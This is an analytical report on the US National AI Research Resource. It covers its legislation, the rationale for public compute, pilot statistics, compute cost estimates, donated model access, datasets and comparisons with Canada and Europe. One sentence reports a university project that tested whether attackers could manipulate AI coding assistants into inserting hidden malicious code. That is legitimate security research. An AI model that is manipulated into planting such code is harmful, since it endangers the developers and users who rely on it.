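The task force proposed a pilot so that researchers would not have to wait for the full system, and the pilot began in 2024. Legislation for a permanent programme has moved more slowly. The task force's plan included draft legislation that would have authorised $440 million a year from 2023 to 2028, and members of both parties introduced a bill to establish NAIRR, the CREATE AI Act, in July 2023. Congress was still at the committee stage nearly three years later, when the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026 for a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte to put NAIRR into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

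A bill lapses if Congress has not passed it by the end of its two-year term, and the current term ends in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. The unanimous vote suggests that support for NAIRR doesn't depend much on which party is in charge. A bigger risk may be that NAIRR becomes tied to a far more divisive proposal to override many state AI laws. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a wider AI law that would do both. Even if a law establishes the programme, Congress would have to fund it in a separate bill.

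### Different reasons for the same programme

Ahmed wants public money for academics because companies neglect valuable but unprofitable work, and because outsiders should be able to check the companies' systems. Official documents include similar reasons but usually give more space to others. The task force set four goals for NAIRR: more innovation, a more diverse research workforce, greater capacity and trustworthy AI. It listed auditing among several fields that would benefit. It also warned that China was threatening America's lead, noting that authors based there had overtaken Americans in citations of AI journal articles. Etchemendy and Li had also combined the case for public-interest research with appeals to the economy and national security.

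Competition with other countries is probably the easier argument to make in Congress, but it is a weaker reason for funding universities, because American companies already provide much of the US lead in AI. Advocates therefore also need to argue that companies build on basic research they would not pay for themselves. Ho and colleagues support this claim with an estimate that 82% of the algorithms in use today came from non-profit groups and universities with government funding.

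That estimate comes from a 2020 paper by Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Yash Sherry, so Thompson, who later wrote with Ahmed, also supplied evidence for the competitiveness case. The estimate is good evidence that public research has mattered to computing in the past, but weaker evidence that giving academics more GPUs now would lead to similar discoveries.

AI Now and Data & Society object to the national rivalry argument for another reason. They call it a "tech cold war" narrative and warn that companies use it to argue that regulation and antitrust cases help China. If they are right, a programme that Congress funds to beat China could make it harder to achieve Ahmed's other aim, closer scrutiny of industry.

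The reason for funding public compute also affects what the government should buy. If the goal is scientific discovery or economic growth, it matters little who owns the computers as long as they are fast and affordable. But a researcher who audits Microsoft's model on Microsoft's computers depends on the company under examination. Ahmed's reasons, which include scrutiny of industry, therefore make a stronger case for publicly owned machines than the official ones do.

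Obernolte's explanation of his bill is close to Ahmed's view. He told the committee that as advanced AI research requires more resources, it might only be "done behind closed doors by large companies", and that it should continue in universities across the country. Roll Call's account of the session doesn't mention Ahmed, and by 2026 the concern was common enough that Obernolte could have heard it from many other sources.

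## What public programmes have delivered

A NAIRR pilot has run since January 2024, though Congress has not yet made the programme permanent. The pilot is the closest thing to a test of the public research cloud Ahmed wanted, and it also covers some of his proposals on data and access to industry's models.

### The NAIRR pilot in numbers

In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the pilot, put the total at more than 800 research projects. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, gives about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, but that count probably also includes university classes.

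Demand for the pilot exceeded supply from the start. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* reports that the first round drew more than 150 proposals and made 35 awards. NSF's director said in FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* that reviewers had judged 50 proposals favourably, so about 15 good proposals seem to have missed out because there were too few machines. Antypas (2025) reported in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* that the pilot had received over 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. Some of the remaining requests were probably still under review rather than refused.

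The amount of computing is modest. ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research* describes new hardware for Delta and DeltaAI, two academic supercomputers in Illinois. Together they give NAIRR projects the equivalent of 2.6 million hours a year on an A100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. That equals about 300 of these chips running non-stop. NAIRR projects also get computing from other public machines and company clouds.

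Companies have donated much of what the pilot offers. On NSF's list of partners, Nvidia's contribution is worth $30 million and Microsoft's $20 million, together almost nine-tenths of the roughly $57 million in gifts with a stated dollar value. Others gave in kind. For example, NSF says the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million hours on the H100, a faster Nvidia chip. According to Antypas, government agencies' resources supported 266 projects by the end of March 2025 and industry's supported 172, with some projects using both. The largest awards came through industry and the Department of Energy. This partly supports AI Now and Data & Society's warning about dependence on large companies, although the companies in the pilot are mostly giving computing away.

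### How an application becomes an allocation

The open call described in Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lets US-based researchers apply for allocations of computing time in any month, and successful projects run for a year. Applicants can choose a machine or let the programme choose. If reviewers like a proposal but the machine is too busy, the programme moves the project to another machine where supply allows, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

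Experience helps applicants at each stage. Under the same guidance, applicants who need GPUs are asked to estimate how many hours they will use and to name the types of GPU on which their code has already run. A department that has never owned a GPU will struggle to do this. The NAIRR Pilot's first call also listed the team's knowledge and experience of advanced computing among its criteria. That is sensible if the aim is to avoid wasting scarce machine time, but it favours universities that already have machines and people to run them.

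Brookings found that large research universities received a considerable share of the first awards. It blamed a tight deadline and a first-come-first-served approach, which favoured universities that could write proposals quickly. It mainly recommends reserving computing time for smaller institutions and, if possible, giving every applicant a minimum amount, similar to the basic allowance in the Stanford blueprint. It also suggests favouring joint proposals from several universities. Monthly deadlines have since made speed less important, but they don't help universities that have nobody to write a proposal.

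The best figures on who benefits from shared machines predate the pilot. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the top class for research activity in the United States, made up about 71% of users of national academic computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. This implies that the average R1 user got only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere, so most of the imbalance comes from who becomes a user rather than how much time each user gets.

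R1 is also a much broader group than the elite universities in Ahmed's 2020 study. It includes the University of Arkansas, for example, so we can't tell from the 71% figure whether the top 50 universities got most of the machines or whether some of the lower-ranked universities that had lost ground in AI benefited too.

Extra machines may do little where nobody can help researchers use them. Brookings reports that mid-ranked and lower-ranked universities lack both research scientists and technical support staff. In slides from a meeting of CASC (2026), an academic computing association, Scotty Strachan of Nevada's public university system said that advanced computing had been available for decades but that the state's institutions had no culture of using it. He blamed administrations that "invest in shiny stuff, not professionals". This is one official's view of one state, but it fits the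 pattern in the R1 figures.

### What an allocation is enough for

The task force's $2.6 billion over six years averages about $433 million a year. That is 0.13% of the $340 billion that industry spent worldwide in 2021, by the Science article's broad measure, and a little under a third of what Alphabet spent on DeepMind in 2019.

Industry's computing capacity has grown since then. Brookings notes that Meta planned to acquire 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, while Summit, then one of the fastest supercomputers open to academics, had about 27,000 older GPUs. The compute used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* At that rate, it grows about 28-fold in the two years between the task force's proposed equipment purchases.

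The government has spent far less than planned. The pilot began with existing agency money and company donations, according to the American Institute of Physics. The new operations centre will receive $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The task force had wanted $55 million to $65 million a year for its central body, though the two bodies' duties may differ.

The formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × word fragments, shows more clearly what these amounts can do. Training a model with 100 billion parameters, about a tenth of the largest sizes that companies disclose, on 10 trillion word fragments requires 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion calculations a second, and 40% of that is a reasonable guess for a well-run training job, so the model would take about 13 million A100 hours.

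The table compares this with several amounts of computing time, converted to A100 hours using each chip's peak speed.

| Computing time | A100 hours, roughly |
|---|---|
| 5,000 hours on one A100 | 5,000 |
| Four A100s for a year | 35,000 |
| A Frontier award of 470,000 node-hours | 2.3 million |
| Delta and DeltaAI's yearly supply to NAIRR | 2.6 million |
| Voltage Park's whole donation | 3.2 million |
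| Training 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion word fragments | 13 million |
| Training one trillion parameters on the same data | 130 million |
| 350,000 H100s for a year | 9.7 billion |

The first row shows the size of one allocation described in NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The allocation supported the work of David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, on a supercomputer in Texas. If those were A100 hours, they could train a model with one billion parameters on about 370 billion word fragments. The second row reflects a 2024 survey, cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, which found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. An allocation of 5,000 hours would keep four GPUs busy for about seven weeks, which is useful to a doctoral student but far too little to train a frontier model.

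Frontier is the kind of machine that Ahmed says academics need to match the size of industry's models, and they can already compete for time on it through a programme called INCITE. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* directed them to that programme. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reports that one of the 2026 awards gives an astrophysicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz 470,000 node-hours. A node is one of the machine's roughly 9,400 computers, each with four GPUs, so the award equals about two days on all of Frontier. Training the 100-billion-parameter model would take the whole machine about 12 days at the same efficiency, and a trillion-parameter model would take four months.

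Ahmed is therefore right about the class of machine, at least for models of that size. But Frontier serves researchers in many sciences, and its managers would have to turn most of them away for months to let one team train a very large model. Academics lack exclusive use of such a machine, and a competition that divides it among many projects won't provide that.

The planned NAIRR budget of $433 million a year is only 0.13% of industry's spending, but it compares better with the cost of training a single model. If an H100 hour costs $3, the smaller of the two training runs would cost about $13 million and the larger about $130 million. These figures exclude staff, data and failed attempts, which can easily cost more than the final run, and the newest frontier models probably need more compute still. Even so, NAIRR could pay for a large public model if it concentrated its money on one, though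 it would then have much less for the hundreds of smaller teams it now supports.

Studying an existing model takes much less computing than training one. With 5,000 GPU hours, researchers could spend almost a month running an open-weight model that needs eight GPUs. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes several projects of this kind. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code, and found a new security risk. Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric is a shared service for examining the internal calculations of large models, so research groups don't each need their own cluster. Antypas says the service's target is models with a trillion parameters.

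These projects are the best evidence for Ahmed's hope that public compute would support scrutiny of AI. But many others apply AI to scientific or practical problems. One trained a model on 134 million images with descriptions to identify crop pests, and another uses AI to plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. Such projects may well be good uses of public money, but they do little to check the power of the largest AI companies.

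### Access to commercial models

NAIRR offers commercial models as well as chips. According to NSF's list of partners, OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society, and up to $250,000 more for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Microsoft's credits can also pay for OpenAI's models. Anthropic gave 10 researchers access to its Claude model for work related to climate change.

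OpenAI's main offer fits Ahmed's idea of an audit best. It saves auditors money but gives them little new access, since anyone can already pay to send questions to these models. Auditors can test the answers for bias or dangerous advice, but the donations don't include the parameters or training data that would help explain them. The companies also choose which subjects to support, and an auditor who relies on a donation from the company being audited has an obvious reason to soften any criticism.

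More GPUs would not fix this. A law requiring companies to give independent researchers access might do more for audits than a large computing budget, and it would cost the government far less.

### Public datasets

The pilot has done more to provide data than its reputation for computing suggests. NASA, the weather agency NOAA and the US Geological Survey contributed datasets, and the Department of Agriculture offered its 2022 farm census. Companies had little immediate reason to collect much of this data, so it fits the Science article's priority. The Allen Institute for AI added Dolma, a very large open collection of text for training language models. Dolma helps with a different problem, which is that companies rarely disclose their models' training data.

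Most of these contributions make existing data easier to access, which is cheaper than collecting new data but may leave users to do the hardest work. Researchers who answered an early NSF request for information said that cleaning and preparing data took significant effort, and that some fields had no large datasets. Health data also raise privacy problems, and a branch of the pilot called NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, is exploring how researchers can work on sensitive records safely. After the first year, Antypas listed access to trusted data as a central challenge. NSF has since linked NAIRR to separate programmes for national data systems and for improving existing scientific datasets.

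### Canada's older programmes

Canada has paid for shared academic computing for much longer. The Science article reports that demand for GPUs on its national platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and that in the years before 2023 the platform could meet only about 20% of that demand. This suggests that a public service can run for a decade and still fall far short of what researchers request. The 20% figure probably exaggerates the shortage, because researchers who expect a partial award have reason to ask for more than they need. In 2024 the Canadian government announced C$2 billion over five years for AI computing, some of it for companies.

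The Canada Research Chairs, which Ahmed uses as a model for keeping top researchers in universities, are also much older than his proposal. Canada allocates most of the chairs according to how much federal research funding each university wins, and reserves some for small institutions. This keeps strong researchers at universities that already do well in research, so it would do little for lower-ranked ones. The most senior chairs bring a university C$200,000 a year, which is useful in most fields but far less than a leading AI company can pay. They are therefore more likely to retain researchers who already prefer university life than to outbid industry.

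The NAIRR pilot supplies machines, data and training, but researchers bring their own funding, most of it from federal agencies. That makes the pilot vulnerable to cuts to that funding. NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, so fewer researchers will have money for the students and engineers who would use the GPUs.

### Pooling machines

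Universities have also begun to share machines among themselves. The National Research Platform, led from San Diego, Nebraska and Massachusetts, links more than 1,400 GPUs at 84 organisations, according to NJEdge (2026), an education network in New Jersey. It handles system management and security centrally and supports institutions outside the R1 group. This central support addresses the shortage of technical staff, and in that respect it answers the 2020 findings better than a larger supercomputer would.

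On 8 October 2026 the White House announced a newer, more ambitious project, the Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium, where SI stands for superintelligence. Its founders include Ahmed's own University of Arkansas, Vanderbilt, Texas at Austin, Mississippi State and eleven others. Albertson (2026), in *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research*, puts their existing investment at about $1 billion. That is more than two years of the planned NAIRR budget, but the universities have already spent or committed the money.

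In *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026), Vanderbilt University promises shared infrastructure and research that no campus could manage alone. Announcements from two universities do not identify a machine or include rules for sharing one. Most of the founders are their states' main research universities, so smaller colleges will benefit only if the consortium admits them. Arkansas also belongs to a four-university group that plans to share computing and apply for grants together, as described in the University of Arkansas's *Mid-South AI Research Consortium to Fuel Innovation*. In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme for state and regional computing hubs, which could fund such groups.

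Europe has gone further towards the pooling among countries that Ahmed proposed. The European Union has committed about €7 billion to its joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, for 2021 to 2027, according to *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025). That is roughly $1.1 billion a year, two and a half times the NAIRR plan, although EuroHPC serves all computational science, not just AI.

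### Does supercomputer time lead to better science?

Bianchini and colleagues also offer the broadest evidence on what researchers achieve with such machines. They collected more than five million papers from 2000 to 2024. They identified AI research by its keywords and supercomputer use by searching the acknowledgements, where scientists usually thank the centre that provided the machine. About 25,000 papers involved both AI and a supercomputer.

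They called a paper novel if it introduced a term that later papers reused. After adjusting for the authors' institutions, past citations and the year, they estimated a 5% chance of novelty for papers that used neither AI nor a supercomputer, 7% to 8% for papers that used one of them, and 16% for papers that used both. Adding the two separate increases to the 5% baseline would give only 9% to 11%, so the combination itself seems to matter. Papers that used both were also more often among the most cited 1%, including 5% of those in biochemistry and related fields.

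These results are encouraging for public computing, but they cannot establish causation. Supercomputer centres choose among proposals, so they tend to pick promising projects by capable teams, which might have done well anyway. Past citations reflect only part of that promise and ability. The measure of novelty may also favour AI, since researchers who build a new model usually give it a new name, which others then repeat.

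The search for acknowledgements is a smaller concern. In checks at Strasbourg and Turin, it found 62% to 70% of the papers that had used a supercomputer, with no false matches. The papers it missed were left in the comparison groups, which would more likely hide a real difference than create one.

The study provides little evidence about academic AI research. Only about 1% of AI papers acknowledged a supercomputer. In 2024, almost 15% of supercomputer papers applied AI to another subject, while 4% tried to improve AI itself. A country that buys more supercomputers may therefore improve its chemistry and biology research before its academics become stronger challengers to AI companies.

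NAIRR could produce better evidence from its own records by comparing the winners with proposals that reviewers liked but the programme could not fund, since both groups passed the same test of merit. The first round had only about 15 such unfunded proposals, too few for firm conclusions, but later rounds could add more. NSF could track both groups' publications and careers, and also check whether computing time made more difference at a lower-ranked university than at Stanford.
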